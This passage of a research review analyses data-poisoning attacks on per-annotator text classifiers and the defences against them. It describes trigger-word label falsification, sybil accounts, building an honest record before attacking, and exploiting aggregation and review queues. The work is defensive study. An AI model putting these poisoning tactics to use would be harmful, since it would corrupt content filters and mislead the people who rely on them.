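The model has to attach each label to the right person. If a platform gives people a new identifier at every visit, everyone is a newcomer and the model is in effect pooled. A stolen account is worse, because the intruder's labels are added to the victim's history. If k of her n labels on trigger texts are false ones from the intruder, her prediction becomes (mλ + k)/(n + λ). With n = 45 and k = 9, it rises from 0.03 to 0.21.

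The defence also depends on the attacker behaving consistently enough for her own parameters to describe her. Once they predict her false labels correctly, those labels leave no error for training to reduce, so they stop changing the shared parts of the model. If she labels sincerely for months and then starts falsifying labels, her parameters still describe her old behaviour, so the new labels produce large errors. Training will reduce those errors partly by changing the shared parts. Random false labels also leave errors, but these probably act more like noise than a steady push in one direction.

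Finally, the people who need protection must have labelled something themselves, preferably texts of the kind under attack. Many users of a content filter have never labelled anything, so separate modelling by itself does not protect them.

Where these conditions hold, however, sincere annotators don't need to be in the majority. If attackers made up 60% of the annotators in the example, a majority vote would mark every trigger text negative, but the shrinkage formula would still predict 0.06 for a sincere annotator with 45 labels.

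### Where false labels still get through

The example assumes that the model can already identify texts containing the trigger word. In practice, a shared encoder has to learn from everyone's labels which features of a text matter. If attackers keep marking trigger texts as negative, training pushes the encoder to represent those texts like negative ones. A sincere annotator's output layer uses the same representation, so the predicted probability that she would mark these texts as negative may rise too. Her own labels can correct this for texts similar to those she has labelled, but much less reliably elsewhere. *Robust and Adaptive Spectral Method for Representation Multi-Task Learning with Contamination* (2025) likewise warns that when a model learns several tasks together, outlier tasks can distort the shared representation unless the method is robust to them.

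Ferdinan and Kocoń think User-ID lost its significant advantage through this route when half the annotators were malicious. They think the model relied more on the text than on the user's token because few people had labelled each text, and that the false labels strongly affected the fine-tuning of the encoder. They also think HuBi-Medium's word biases helped prevent large changes in the encoder. That is plausible, but part of the damage may have moved from the encoder to the word biases, which all annotators also share.

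An attacker can also gain influence by opening more accounts. The shrinkage formula held the pooled prediction fixed, whereas a real model learns it together with the personal deviations. If it does so with the same penalty, an account with n labels on trigger texts has a weight of nλ/(n + λ) in the pooled prediction. This weight never exceeds λ, which limits the influence an attacker can gain by submitting many labels from one account. But the limit applies to each account separately. With λ = 5, one account with 45 false labels has a weight of 4.5, while 45 accounts with one false label each have a combined weight of 37.5.

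Suppose there are also 100 sincere annotators with 45 labels each, who have a combined weight of 450. The single attacking account raises the shared prediction to about 0.01, and the 45 small accounts raise it to about 0.08. A pooled model that counts every label equally would predict about 0.01 in both cases, because the number of false labels is the same. A newcomer is therefore worse off with the per-annotator model when the attack comes from many small accounts, which fits Mokhberian and colleagues' warning about coordinated minorities. The sincere annotators remain well protected, with predictions below 0.01.

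An attacker can also label sincerely most of the time, which almost completely defeats a model with one constant per annotator. If a share q of the texts contains the trigger word, that model predicts m(1 − q) for a sincere annotator on a trigger text. At q = 0.5 this is 0.15, as before, but at q = 0.05 it is 0.285, because the attackers' average labels then hardly differ from other annotators'. A model with interactions can still isolate the false labels, but only once it has enough labels on trigger texts to distinguish the attackers from sincere annotators, with whom they agree on all other texts.

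A manipulator can create many identities, give the promoted products high ratings, and rate everything else indistinguishably from honest users. According to Yan and Van Roy, earlier research had found this scheme effective against recommender systems.

Yan and Van Roy's bound limits the average distortion over n products to (1/n) ln(1/(1 − r)). The total is therefore at most ln(1/(1 − r)), but manipulators could use all of it on one product without violating the bound. In the worked example, moving a sincere newcomer's prediction for her first trigger text from 0 to 0.30 is a distortion of ln(1/0.7), the entire total allowed when r = 0.3. Yan and Van Roy acknowledge that they cannot guarantee anything about an individual product, and the average over the other products hardly matters to an attacker with a single target.

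### How much should people share when some are hostile?

Fully separate models would stop all influence through shared parameters, but the model of a person with few labels could then learn nothing from other people's labels. Researchers have studied this trade-off mathematically in federated learning, in which many participants train models together without handing over their data. Each participant calculates how the model should change to fit their own data and sends only that change, called an update, to a central server. A hostile participant, known as a Byzantine client, may send anything.

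Allouah, El Mrini and colleagues (2024), in *Fine-Tuning Personalization in Federated Learning to Mitigate Adversarial Clients*, start with the simplest version of the problem. Each participant wants to estimate the true mean of her own data from n observations. Her estimate gives a weight of 1 − w to her own average and a weight of w to a combination of everybody's averages. Fewer than half of the participants are hostile. The server doesn't know which ones, so it combines the averages with a robust aggregation rule, such as a trimmed mean, which discards the most extreme values. The team derives an upper bound on the expected squared error, and the weight that minimises this bound is

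w* = A / ((1 + κ)A + D² + κΔ²), with A = (1 − 1/H) σ²/n

Here H is the number of honest participants and σ² is the variance of each participant's observations. D is the distance between this participant's true mean and the average of the honest participants' true means, and Δ² is the average of D² over all honest participants. κ measures how far hostile participants can pull the aggregation rule's output away from the honest average. With good rules, κ is roughly proportional to the share of participants who are hostile.

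If κ is 0 and there are many honest participants, the formula reduces to w* = σ²/(σ² + nD²). This is the weight λ/(n + λ) from the worked example, with λ = σ²/D². The penalty should therefore be strong when a person's labels are noisy and weak when she really differs from other people. Attackers increase κ, which lowers the weight she should give to others.

The team simulated 600 participants with 20 observations each. The observations had a standard deviation of 15, and the participants' true means had a standard deviation of 2. The formula then gives a weight of about 0.74 without attackers, 0.59 with 100 attackers and 0.49 with 150. With 200 observations per participant, the weight with 100 attackers would fall to 0.18. The formula minimises a bound, so its weight may not be exactly the best one, but the best weights in the simulations followed similar trends. Even with 150 attackers,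 a well-chosen weight halved the error compared with using only one's own data.

Allouah and colleagues reach similar conclusions for classification. A participant should share nothing if other people's data differ too much from her own, given how much data she has. In experiments with 20 participants, nine of them hostile, full sharing gave accuracy below 50% even with robust aggregation.

More data per annotator also helps when annotators share a representation, as they do in most of the designs above. *Learning from Similar Linear Representations* (Tian, Gu and Feng, 2023) studies this for linear regression when a share ε of the tasks is arbitrarily corrupted. A task here would correspond to predicting one annotator's labels. When sharing is useful at all, no method can avoid a worst-case error term proportional to εr/√n, up to logarithmic factors, where r is the number of shared features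 and n is the number of examples per task. Quadrupling each annotator's data therefore halves this term. The paper also presents two methods that perform at least as well as learning from each task alone, even when the tasks have little in common.

*Byzantine-Robust Federated Representation Learning* (Toso, Anderson and colleagues, 2026) comes closest to the multi-task design. Each participant has their own output layer, and all participants train a shared nonlinear encoder. In each round, participants first fit their output layers and then send encoder updates, which the server combines with a robust rule.

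Their analysis adds another reason to expect separate modelling to help. A server cannot easily tell a hostile update from an honest participant's update based on unusual data. When personal output layers account for the differences between honest participants, their updates to the encoder become more alike, so a robust rule can follow them more closely. The guarantee requires a sufficiently small share of attackers, enough data per participant, an encoder that starts close to the right solution, and honest participants whose data fit a common representation.

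With 50 honest and five hostile participants per round, the personalised model was 38 to 42 percentage points more accurate than a single shared model on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs. Most of that gap may have nothing to do with attackers, because each participant had images from only two of the ten classes, which gives a personal output layer a large advantage even if everyone is honest. A test on handwritten characters is more informative. The personalised model stayed near 90% accuracy as the number of honest participants fell to ten, with five attackers still present, while the shared model deteriorated sharply. On exam scores from 139 schools, the personalised model reduced the error by 3.5% to 17.7%.

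The shared model in these comparisons also used robust aggregation, so Toso and colleagues' results don't indicate how well personal output layers would resist attacks without it. The per-annotator models described earlier instead add up everyone's losses, but their attackers are weaker, because an annotator can submit only permitted labels, whereas a Byzantine client can send an update of any size. The theory assumes a stronger attacker and a stronger defence than these models have, so its guarantees do not carry over to them.

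A developer could add the missing defence by calculating each annotator's update to the encoder separately and combining the updates with a robust rule. Le and Moothedath (2025), in *Byzantine Resilient Federated Multi-Task Representation Learning*, use such a rule to train the shared layers, then freeze them and fit only a new output layer for each newcomer. A newcomer would still need to provide some labels. The attackers in the experiments added random noise to their updates, which is much cruder than falsifying labels on one chosen subject. With annotators, a robust rule could also discard updates from sincere people with rare views, unless their output layers had already accounted for the difference.

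## What happened when malicious annotators were simulated?

The earliest direct test found so far is in Ferdinan and Kocoń's 2023 paper. They took real labels, falsified some of them as an attacker might, and trained a pooled model and two per-annotator models on the altered data. They then measured how well each model predicted the labels of annotators whose labels they had not changed.

### The simulated attack

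The labels came from GoEmotions, whose annotators could apply one or more of 28 labels to a Reddit comment, or mark it as unclear. Because some emotions are far more common than others, Ferdinan and Kocoń grouped them into four sentiments: positive (12 emotions, including joy and gratitude), negative (11, including anger and grief), ambiguous (confusion, curiosity, realisation and surprise) and neutral. For each text and annotator, a model estimates how likely that annotator is to apply each sentiment, on a scale from 0 to 1.

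The researchers kept half of the 82 annotators as a control group with unchanged labels and drew the attackers from the other half. They chose fifteen trigger words from the 500 most frequent words in the dataset, including "guy", "god", "government", "racist" and several swear words. To falsify the label of a text containing one of these words, they switched the negative label on and the other three off. For example, an attacker's positive label for "That guy saved my weekend" would become negative.

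Some falsified labels are the same as the originals, because people often see texts containing "dumb" or "racist" as negative. The percentages of falsified labels below therefore overstate how many labels changed.

All the models use DistilBERT, a smaller and faster version of BERT, with every layer adjusted during training. The pooled model uses only the text, while User-ID adds an annotator token and HuBi-Medium adds a user vector and word biases. The validation data, used to check a model during training, also contained falsified labels. This is realistic because a developer who doesn't know about an attack can't keep falsified labels out of the validation data.

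The test covered only the control group, so the scores measure the harm to sincere annotators. These annotators also had labels in the training data, so the results don't apply to new annotators.

### How R² measures the damage

Ferdinan and Kocoń scored the models with R², which compares a model's squared error with that of always guessing the average:

R² = 1 − Σ(y − ŷ)² / Σ(y − ȳ)²

Here y is a person's actual label (0 or 1), ŷ is the prediction and ȳ is the average label. A perfect model scores 100%, and a model that always predicts the average scores 0%. The score is negative if the model does worse than that.

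Suppose sincere people mark 30% of texts as negative. Always predicting 0.30 gives an average squared error of 0.21, and a model with an R² of 25% has an error of about 0.16. If that model's predictions were right on average and an attack raises them all by 0.10, the error grows by 0.01 and R² falls by about five percentage points.

R² measures overall accuracy, not how often the attackers got the result they wanted, which the study doesn't report. A filter that hides negative comments would apply a threshold to the predictions, and a drop in R² doesn't show how many comments would end up on the wrong side of it.

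### Attackers who falsify some of their labels

The first experiment compared the pooled model with User-ID on 18,326 labels, all for texts containing a trigger word. Everyone in the experimental group was an attacker, so attackers made up half of the annotators throughout. The probability that an attacker would falsify a label varied from 0 to 0.5 in steps of 0.125. The table includes only the scores that Ferdinan and Kocoń state exactly.

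| Probability of falsifying | Pooled model, R² | User-ID, R² | User-ID's lead (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 24.87% | 28.22% | 3.35 |
| 0.375 | 19.68% | 27.50% | 7.82 |
| 0.5 | 13.56% | 26.73% | 13.17 |

Only part of User-ID's 13.17-point lead at the highest attack level reflects resistance to attack. It already led by 3.35 points before any labels were falsified, because knowing whose label to predict also helps on ordinary data. Sarumi and colleagues found the same on GoEmotions with a different encoder and measure. Adding a user token raised average F1 over six emotions from 68.6 to 70.2, with a gain of 2.6 points for disgust but only 0.7 for joy.

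The drop in each model's score is a better measure of its resistance. Between the lowest and highest levels of attack, the pooled model lost 11.31 points, or 45% of its original score, while the personalised User-ID model lost 1.49 points, or 5%. User-ID's lead over the pooled model therefore grew by 9.82 points under attack.

User-ID's small loss may be partly random variation. Ferdinan and Kocoń write that its score changed by roughly 0.35 to 0.93 points at each step. Three falls of that size would total at least about 1.05 points, but the score fell by only 0.72 over the first three steps. It must therefore have risen at least once as the attack got worse.

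The pooled model lost an average of 1.73 points per step up to a probability of 0.375, then 6.12 points in the last step. Ferdinan and Kocoń suggest that the model could not converge properly with so many malicious labels. However, much of the acceleration follows from arithmetic. The best pooled prediction for a text is its average label, so a share f of false labels moves the prediction by f times the distance between the sincere average and the false label. The extra squared error for sincere people is the square of that movement, so doubling the share of false labels quadruples that error.

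When half the annotators attack, the share of false labels rises from 0 to 25% in four equal steps. The total damage after each step should grow in the ratio 1:4:9:16, so the last step should cause 7/16 of the final total, or 44%. In the experiment it caused 54%. The difference may be due to a failure to converge or to chance.

This experiment was also easy for a per-annotator model. Every text contained a trigger word, so an attacker looked like someone who finds everything more negative than other people do. A model could handle that by learning one constant for each annotator. An attacker who wants to damage one politician or group would probably label other subjects sincerely, which a constant can't capture. The second experiment comes closer to this case.

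### More attackers, with ordinary texts mixed in

For the second experiment, Ferdinan and Kocoń used 18,198 labels for texts with a trigger word and the same number for texts without one. They chose the second half to even out the four sentiments. Attackers now falsified every label they gave to texts with a trigger word and none of their other labels. The researchers raised the share of attackers among all annotators from 0 to 50% in steps of ten percentage points and added HuBi-Medium to the comparison.

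With up to 30% attackers, the three models did not differ significantly. This was true even with no attackers, although User-ID had led by 3.35 points on data without an attack in the first experiment. One possible reason is that the training data included fewer labels from each annotator under test. The design sets aside 15% of the texts to represent the labels people give when they first join a system. If the annotators under test contributed only those labels to training, they contributed about 67 each, compared with about 156 in the first experiment.

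At 10% and 20% attackers, the pooled model even had the highest average score. The paper's explanation is that attackers always switched the neutral label off, which happened to match what most sincere people had chosen for the same texts. The differences weren't significant, though, so they may not need an explanation. The neutral label was also hard to predict. The chart of neutral scores has a scale from −10% to 4%, so no model did much better on that label than guessing the average.

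With 30% attackers, both per-annotator models began to outperform the pooled model, but not significantly. At 40%, both were significantly better than the pooled model, by a wide margin. At 50%, HuBi-Medium was significantly better than both other models, while User-ID no longer differed significantly from the pooled model.

Ferdinan and Kocoń call HuBi-Medium stable, and it lost the least of the three models. It lost about 1.05 points for each additional 10% of attackers up to 30%, then 2.4 and 3.12 points for the next two 10% increases. The total loss was nearly nine points, about six times what User-ID lost in the first experiment. A substantial part of the attack therefore still affected sincere people, even with the best model.

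The results also varied by sentiment. At 40% attackers, User-ID was significantly better than the pooled model on the ambiguous, neutral and negative labels, but worse than both other models on the positive label. People tend to agree about which texts are positive, so Ferdinan and Kocoń suspect that pooling everyone's labels often gives more accurate predictions for this label than modelling individuals does. HuBi-Medium matched the pooled model on the positive label up to 30% attackers and beat it above that, which they attribute to its word biases.

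They did not train HuBi-Medium without the word biases, or with the biases but without the user vectors, so its advantage at 50% could come from either part or from the two working together.

### Why User-ID lost its advantage

Ferdinan and Kocoń blame User-ID's failure at 50% on damage to the shared encoder, which they trace to the small number of annotators per text. They expect User-ID to do better with more, but no text in GoEmotions has more than five annotators, so they left testing this for later work.

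This can't be the whole explanation. The two experiments used nearly the same trigger texts, with about as many annotators per text, and User-ID had resisted the attack well in the first one. But in the second experiment, half of the labels on trigger texts were false, compared with at most about a quarter in the first. User-ID also had to learn that the attackers were unusual only when a trigger word appeared, which takes more data than learning that they are negative about everything.

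Both experiments used only fully fine-tuned models. Freezing the encoder would have helped to separate these explanations, because false labels couldn't have changed it. If User-ID had then kept its lead, that would have shown that the damage came through the encoder.

### Comparing the amount of poison

The two experiments appear to conflict. In the first, User-ID was well ahead when about 25% of the labels on trigger texts were false. In the second, neither per-annotator model had a significant lead at 20% or 30%.

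Much of the conflict disappears once the ordinary texts in the second experiment are considered, because an attack on trigger words should do little harm to predictions for texts without them. The last column of the table estimates the damage to a pooled model by squaring the share of false labels on trigger texts and multiplying the result by the share of texts that contain a trigger word. The worst case in the first experiment has a value of 1.

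| Setting | False labels, trigger texts | False labels, all texts | Estimated damage |
|---|---|---|---|
| First experiment, probability 0.125 | 6% | 6% | 0.06 |
| First experiment, probability 0.25 | 12.5% | 12.5% | 0.25 |
| First experiment, probability 0.375 | 19% | 19% | 0.56 |
| First experiment, probability 0.5 | 25% | 25% | 1.00 |
| Second experiment, 10% attackers | 10% | 5% | 0.08 |
| Second experiment, 20% attackers | 20% | 10% | 0.32 |
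| Second experiment, 30% attackers | 30% | 15% | 0.72 |
| Second experiment, 40% attackers | 40% | 20% | 1.28 |
| Second experiment, 50% attackers | 50% | 25% | 2.00 |

On this estimate, a 30% share of attackers in the second experiment does less damage than the worst case of the first, and a 40% share does more. The per-annotator models began to lead significantly at about this level. The largest attack in each experiment falsified 25% of all labels, but the second should have been twice as harmful because its false labels were concentrated on half of the texts.

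The estimate is rough because it assumes that the pooled model distinguishes trigger texts from other texts perfectly, and that attackers label as much as everyone else. Some people labelled far more than others in GoEmotions. Sarumi and colleagues report a standard deviation of 2,292 labels per annotator, nearly as large as the average. If labels on the trigger texts varied as much, eight randomly chosen attackers, about 10% of the annotators, would typically supply between 7% and 13% of the labels. If half the annotators were attackers, they would typically supply between 45% and 55%.

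### How well the claims hold up

The abstract states that the personalised model "outperforms the baseline consistently at any malicious annotation level". This is true of the first experiment but not the second, in which the pooled model appeared to be ahead at 10% and 20% attackers. The introduction adds that the advantage grows with the number of attackers, but User-ID's advantage doesn't grow between 40% and 50%. The conclusion is more careful and reports a benefit in the second experiment only above 30% attackers.

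In the first experiment, Ferdinan and Kocoń ran each configuration five times and analysed its best result. This selection makes every model look better than it usually is, especially if its scores vary a lot from run to run. The difference of almost ten points between the losses is probably too large to have arisen this way, but a loss as small as 1.49 points might have. The claim that User-ID's performance barely fell is therefore less certain than the claim that it fell much less than the pooled model's.

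The second experiment avoids this problem because its scores are averages over ten folds, each testing a different group of annotators. But each fold's score depended on only about four people and 270 labels, because the 82 annotators were split into ten folds and only the control group was tested. Scores from such small groups vary widely, which makes real differences hard to detect. Ferdinan and Kocoń also compared the models with a t-test for independent samples, although the models were presumably tested on the same people. A paired test, which compares two models fold by fold, would have been more sensitive. The lack of a significant difference below 40% is therefore weak evidence that the models were equally good.

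Some of the significant differences, however, could be due to chance. Comparing three pairs of models at six levels of attack, on four sentiments and their average, takes 90 tests. At the usual 5% threshold, four or five of these would be significant even if the models were all equally good, and the paper reports no correction for this. The large leads at 40% and 50% are less likely to be due to chance than the results for single sentiments.

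The simulated attackers were also unsophisticated. They all applied one fixed rule to common words from the first label to the last. None opened extra accounts, built an honest record before attacking, or chose texts on which sincere people disagreed. *An Equivalence Between Data Poisoning and Byzantine Gradient Attacks* (2022) had already described a much stronger attack, in which a strategic participant steers personalised models towards a chosen target with very little data.

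Ferdinan and Kocoń did not compare personalisation with any other defence. They describe existing methods, such as comparing a model periodically with a clean one or analysing when ratings arrive, as costly, unreliable or not always applicable, and they offer personalisation to complement these methods rather than replace them. Training the pooled model again with all of the attackers' labels removed would have shown what a perfect filter could achieve, and how close the per-annotator models come to that without knowing who the attackers are.

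All these results come from one small language model and one dataset of Reddit comments, with a few dozen people each labelling many of them. Ferdinan and Kocoń call for tests on other tasks and datasets and against more sophisticated attacks.

### Related tests since 2023

No independent replication of these experiments is known. The closest later test is of a different kind of model. *Learning from Crowds with Unsupervised Item Response Models* (2026) examines methods adapted from educational testing, which infer an item's true label by estimating each annotator's ability and each item's difficulty. The researchers replaced all the labels from up to half of the annotators in the Dopanim dataset with random ones. Every method coped with a few such annotators, and the models' advantage over a majority vote grew as the number of such annotators rose.

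The pattern resembles Ferdinan and Kocoń's second experiment, where modelling annotators helped mainly when there were many attackers. It isn't a replication, though, because the item response models assume that each item has one right answer, so they estimate an annotator's reliability rather than her perspective. Random labels also resemble spam more than attacks.

The defence may protect some sincere annotators less than others. *Who Do Perspectivist Models Predict Well?* (Lowmanstone, Sivakumar and colleagues, 2026) evaluated several kinds of per-annotator model, without attackers, on a large collection of datasets with ordered labels, such as ratings on a scale. The models generally predicted people better if those people tended to agree with others. Ferdinan and Kocoń published only averages over the control group, and such an average could stay high even if sincere dissenters, who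 are already harder to predict, lost much more accuracy than everyone else.

Lowmanstone and colleagues also found no significant positive correlation between how much a person had labelled and how well the models predicted that person's labels. This is surprising because Sarumi and colleagues found that the number of labels per annotator mattered most. The two findings may be compatible, since Sarumi and colleagues compared whole datasets of different sizes, and a dataset with more labels per person also gives the shared encoder more to learn from. The difference matters for defence against attacks because, if protection depends on a person's own labels, people who label little remain exposed. Ferdinan and Kocoń's averages don't show whether such people were exposed.

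## How is one decision drawn from many modelled annotators?

A per-annotator model predicts how each person would label a text, and Ferdinan and Kocoń tested their models one person at a time. A moderation filter has to show or hide a post for everybody, so its developer must turn many predictions into one decision. Attackers can regain influence at this step. A model that has isolated an attacker's false labels also accurately predicts the false labels she would give to new posts. If those predictions count towards the decision, she can get the result she wants without changing the prediction for anyone else.

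### Counting every modelled annotator

Mostafazadeh Davani and colleagues let every modelled annotator vote on every text, because their model has no list of who labelled it.

Suppose a model covers 14 sincere annotators and six attackers, and correctly predicts how all 20 would label each comment. On one comment, the sincere annotators split 8 to 6 for "harmless". The attackers want it hidden, so they vote "harmful" and flip the majority to 12 to 8 for "harmful". If all 14 sincere annotators consider a comment harmless, the attackers lose 14 to 6. They can flip a decision only if the sincere margin is smaller than the number of attackers, so they would reverse a 9–5 split but only tie a 10–4 one.

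Modelled votes can be this close in practice. For one Gab comment about whether the Democrats are guilty of treason, the multi-task model of Mostafazadeh Davani and colleagues predicted "hate" for 39% of the annotators, or seven of 18. If three of the other eleven had been attackers campaigning against such comments, the result would have been 10 to 8 for "hate".

A vote of this kind can also let an attacker influence more items. When a developer merges labels item by item, each annotator affects the gold labels of only the items she labelled. A modelled annotator votes on every text, including those she never saw, and her vote counts equally however few labels she gave. In GoEmotions, according to *Beyond Majority Voting*, the number of labels per annotator ranged from three to 4,800. If the 14 sincere annotators in the example had given 1,000 labels each and the six attackers 100 each,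 the attackers would have supplied 4% of the labels but would cast 30% of the votes.

This is an inference from how the vote works, and no published test of it is known. An attacker needs some labels before the model will predict hostile votes for her, but perhaps not many. In the earlier shrinkage formula, with λ = 5 and a shared prediction near zero, about five false labels on trigger texts raise the prediction for the attacker's own account to 0.5.

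Modelling each annotator also extends sincere annotators' votes to items they didn't label, which can work against attackers. Allouah, Guerraoui and colleagues point out in *Robust Sparse Voting* (2022) that honest voters on a large platform cannot score everything, so a single malicious voter can set the score of any item the honest voters missed. In their simulations with attackers, honest voters scored about 8% of the items and malicious voters scored all of them. A per-annotator model would predict the missing sincere votes. Modelling everyone therefore probably weakens attackers who label far more than other people, but strengthens attackers who label far less.

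### Averages and medians

If the model predicts ratings, the developer can average them or take their median. Suppose ratings run from 0 (harmless) to 100 (harmful), and the six attackers always give 100. The table shows the merged score for two texts. The last column uses a rule from *Robust Sparse Voting*, explained below.

| Ratings from the 14 sincere annotators | Attackers included? | Mean | Median | Regularised median, L = 5 |
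|---|---|---|---|---|
| All give 10 | No | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| All give 10 | Yes | 37 | 10 | 10 |
| Eight give 10, six give 60 | No | 31 | 10 | 10 |
| Eight give 10, six give 60 | Yes | 52 | 60 | 20 |

The median ignores the attackers when sincere people agree, but on the divided text it jumps by 50 points, more than twice as far as the mean. Allouah, Guerraoui and colleagues prove that neither rule puts a fixed limit on how far one voter can move a score. Their alternative, the quadratically regularised median, chooses the score z that minimises

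z²/(2L) + Σ_n |z − θ_n|

where θ_n is the rating from voter n. Each rating pulls the score towards itself with a force of 1, however far away it is, while the first term pulls the score back towards zero with a force of z/L. One voter can therefore move the score by at most L, and F attackers by at most F × L.

The limit also restricts sincere annotators. If 14 of them all rate a text at 90 and nobody else votes, the score with L = 5 is only 70, because 14 people cannot pull it any further from zero. The developer has to choose L to suit the number of annotators and accept zero as the default when few people vote. In the simulations, the team's full voting method coped better with malicious voters when L was small than when there was no limit. The simulated voters scored the items themselves, so the result does not directly cover predicted ratings.

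Some developers merge even earlier, by averaging the models themselves. *Proportional Aggregation of Preferences for Sequential Decision Making* (2023) describes this as a common approach in virtual democracy, a proposal to automate decisions by predicting each person's preferences and applying a voting rule to the predictions. Averaging produces a single model again, and an attacker with extreme parameters could influence it more than they could with one vote. The paper instead queries each model and then holds a vote. It does this to be fair to people with different preferences, but a rule that gives minorities a proportional say over a series of decisions would presumably give one to a coordinated group of attackers too.

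### Choosing a panel

A developer can base the decision on a selected panel of modelled annotators instead of all of them. *Jury Learning* (Gordon, Patel and colleagues, 2022) presents a method for doing this in comment moderation. The developer decides what kinds of people should fill the panel, which usually has twelve seats. Six seats might go to women and six to men, with a set number for each racial group. The developer can also name particular annotators or change the panel according to the subject of the comment.

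The system draws annotators at random to fill the twelve seats and predicts how each would rate the comment. For ratings, it averages these predictions. It repeats the draw to get 100 juries and reports the median of their averages. The dataset contained 107,620 comments, each rated for toxicity from 0 to 4 by five annotators from a pool of 17,280. The model's predictions for individuals were off by 0.61 points on average, compared with 0.90 for a model that used only the text and 0.81 for one that used annotators' demographic groups but not their identities.

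Gordon and colleagues write that taking the median makes the verdict resistant to wrong predictions about a few jurors, but less so to systematic errors that affect most of them. They didn't test hostile jurors. If attackers are spread through the pool, most juries will contain about the same number of them, and the median won't remove their influence.

Suppose sincere jurors would rate a comment at 0.5, attackers would rate it at 4, and the filter treats any average of 1 or more as toxic. One attacker on a jury of twelve raises the average to 0.79, and two raise it to 1.08. The typical jury has at least two attackers once they make up about 14% of the eligible annotators. If jurors cast yes-or-no votes instead, attackers would have to make up more than half of the pool to hide a comment that every sincere juror considered harmless. In this example, whether each jury averages or votes matters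 more than taking the median across juries afterwards.

Attackers could also exploit reserved seats by falsely claiming to belong to a small group. Only 54 of the 11,262 annotators in the test data were conservative Hispanic men. If 27 hostile accounts claimed that identity, they would supply a third of the candidates for any seat reserved for the group, while making up about 0.2% of all annotators. The dataset relied on what annotators reported about themselves. Checking those reports would make false claims harder but would require even more private information. Gordon and colleagues already worry that details such as sexual orientation could leak.

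The person who composes the panel has considerable power. Gordon and colleagues asked moderators of online communities to design juries and analysed 16 of these juries. On average, a jury reversed 13.6% of a conventional classifier's decisions. The reversals were mostly on divisive comments, where pairs of annotators had disagreed 46.4% of the time, compared with 37.2% on the rest. Attackers also have their best chance of changing a vote where annotators sincerely disagree, so the panel's composition is likely to matter most on the comments that are easiest to attack.

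A developer could exclude a group on purpose or include harmful jurors by mistake, and a platform could blame the jury for a decision the platform itself made. Gordon and colleagues therefore recommend publishing the jury's composition and letting affected people contest it. The jury still can't include people who never labelled anything or groups that the dataset didn't record.

It is also hard to show that one panel is better than another. Fleisig, Blodgett and colleagues note that researchers have no good way to evaluate a model's single output except by comparing it with the merged gold label. That comparison favours whoever was in the majority when the labels were collected, and it could give the worse panel a higher score if attackers had corrupted the labels.

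Mostafazadeh Davani and colleagues suggest a more automatic method of keeping only the annotators whose labels the model predicts best. This could backfire under attack, because an attacker who follows a simple rule, such as marking every text with a certain name as hateful, may be easier to predict than a sincere annotator who weighs each text. The researchers also warn against selecting or weighting annotators merely to match the majority label better, since this could exclude people with minority views.

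### One vote per group

Agreement-based clustering gives each group of like-minded annotators one vote, usually out of three. If an attacker's accounts are all in the same group, they get only that one vote, even if they make up 60% of the annotators.

The same rule can magnify a small attack. Two attackers among 20 annotators have 10% of the individual votes, but if the algorithm makes them one of three groups, they have a third of the group votes and decide the result whenever the two sincere groups disagree. Groups with little data, such as the smallest one for the Nigerian Pidgin tweets, also get a full vote.

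Attackers might also spread across the groups. The algorithm groups annotators by comparing their labels on all the items they share, so an attacker could join a group by imitating it on ordinary texts and falsify only the labels that concern her target. The developer still decides the number of groups, and a dissenter's view is lost from the result if her group outvotes her.

### Counting vetted people

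Tournesol is a website where volunteers judge which YouTube videos should be recommended more widely. It gives more weight to users whom there is reason to trust. *Solidago* (Hoang, Beylerian and colleagues, 2022) describes the system that has run the site since September 2023. The system learns a separate model of each user's preferences from pairs of videos the user has compared, then merges the resulting scores using rules that limit each user's influence.

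A user gains full trust by confirming an email address from a domain where creating many fake accounts is hard, such as the World Health Organization's. An address from a free provider such as Proton doesn't count. Trusted users can vouch for others. Someone who vouches for k people gives each of them 0.8/(5 + k) of a vote, so a hostile user who vouches for hundreds of fake accounts gives them directly less than 0.8 of a vote in total.

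Tournesol still gives users who lack full trust a limited amount of extra voting weight on each video. Together they get two votes plus 10% of the total trust of the people who rated the video. In the earlier example, with 14 fully trusted sincere annotators and six unvetted attackers, the allowance would be 3.4 votes. The attackers could still flip an 8–6 split, to 9.4 against 8, but not a 9–5 split. The allowance would be the same with 1,000 fake accounts instead of six.

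This makes vetting particularly useful against someone with many accounts. It is less useful against a real person with an approved address, because the check shows only that she is probably not a duplicate and can't establish that she is sincere. Hoang and colleagues acknowledge that even participants in a closed system may be malicious, corrupted or hacked. They also call relying only on pre-approved users "very exclusive", since people without the right employer, university or contacts would have no say. A text filter that counted only vetted annotators would also need those people to label enough texts for the model to predict their labels well.

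### Leaving the predictions separate

A platform can avoid merging by showing each user what the model predicts that user would accept. Attackers then have no vote in anyone else's feed, although their labels can still affect it through the shared encoder. This approach suits a personal filter that hides insults or ranks posts, but it can't be used to decide whether to delete a post for everyone. New users also still depend on some merged prediction.

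When a decision must apply to everyone, the platform can refer difficult cases to human moderators. Mostafazadeh Davani and colleagues propose referring texts on which the modelled annotators disagree. They measure disagreement by multiplying the share of annotators on one side by the share on the other, which gives a value between 0 and 0.25. On the Gab Hate Corpus, disagreement averaged 0.049 when the model's majority label was right and 0.170 when it was wrong.

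*A Collaborative Content Moderation Framework for Toxicity Detection* (Villate-Castillo, Del Ser and Sanz, 2024) uses a similar arrangement without modelling individual annotators. Its model predicts how toxic a comment is and how much annotators would disagree about it, and moderators set the level of disagreement that triggers a review.

Human review takes the final decision away from the attackers, but they can still influence which texts get reviewed. In the example with 20 annotators, the comment that all 14 sincere people consider harmless has a disagreement of 0 without the attackers and 0.21 with them. With a review threshold of 0.20, it would go to a moderator, along with every other harmless comment that the attackers targeted. A large enough campaign could fill the queue with comments on which sincere people agree, and delay the decisions that need a person.

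## How do filtering and reliability weighting compare?

Filtering and reliability weighting were both in use long before per-annotator models. Filtering removes suspect annotators before training. Reliability weighting keeps everyone's labels but estimates how often each annotator is right and weights their labels accordingly. Ferdinan and Kocoń tested neither method, so any comparison has to rest on how the methods work and on tests with careless annotators.

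### Estimating error rates without knowing the truth

Reliability weighting began with medical records, which can contain conflicting answers to the same question. Dawid and Skene (1979), in *Maximum Likelihood Estimation of Observer Error‐Rates Using the EM Algorithm*, showed how to estimate each observer's error rates without knowing the right answers.

Their model gives each annotator a table of probabilities. The entry π_r(c, l) is the probability that annotator r gives label l to an item whose true label is c. A yes-or-no task needs only two numbers per annotator, such as how often she recognises hateful comments and how often she recognises harmless ones. The calculation goes in rounds:

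1. Estimate how likely each label is to be the true one for each item, starting from the share of votes.
2. Use these estimates to calculate how often each annotator gives each label.
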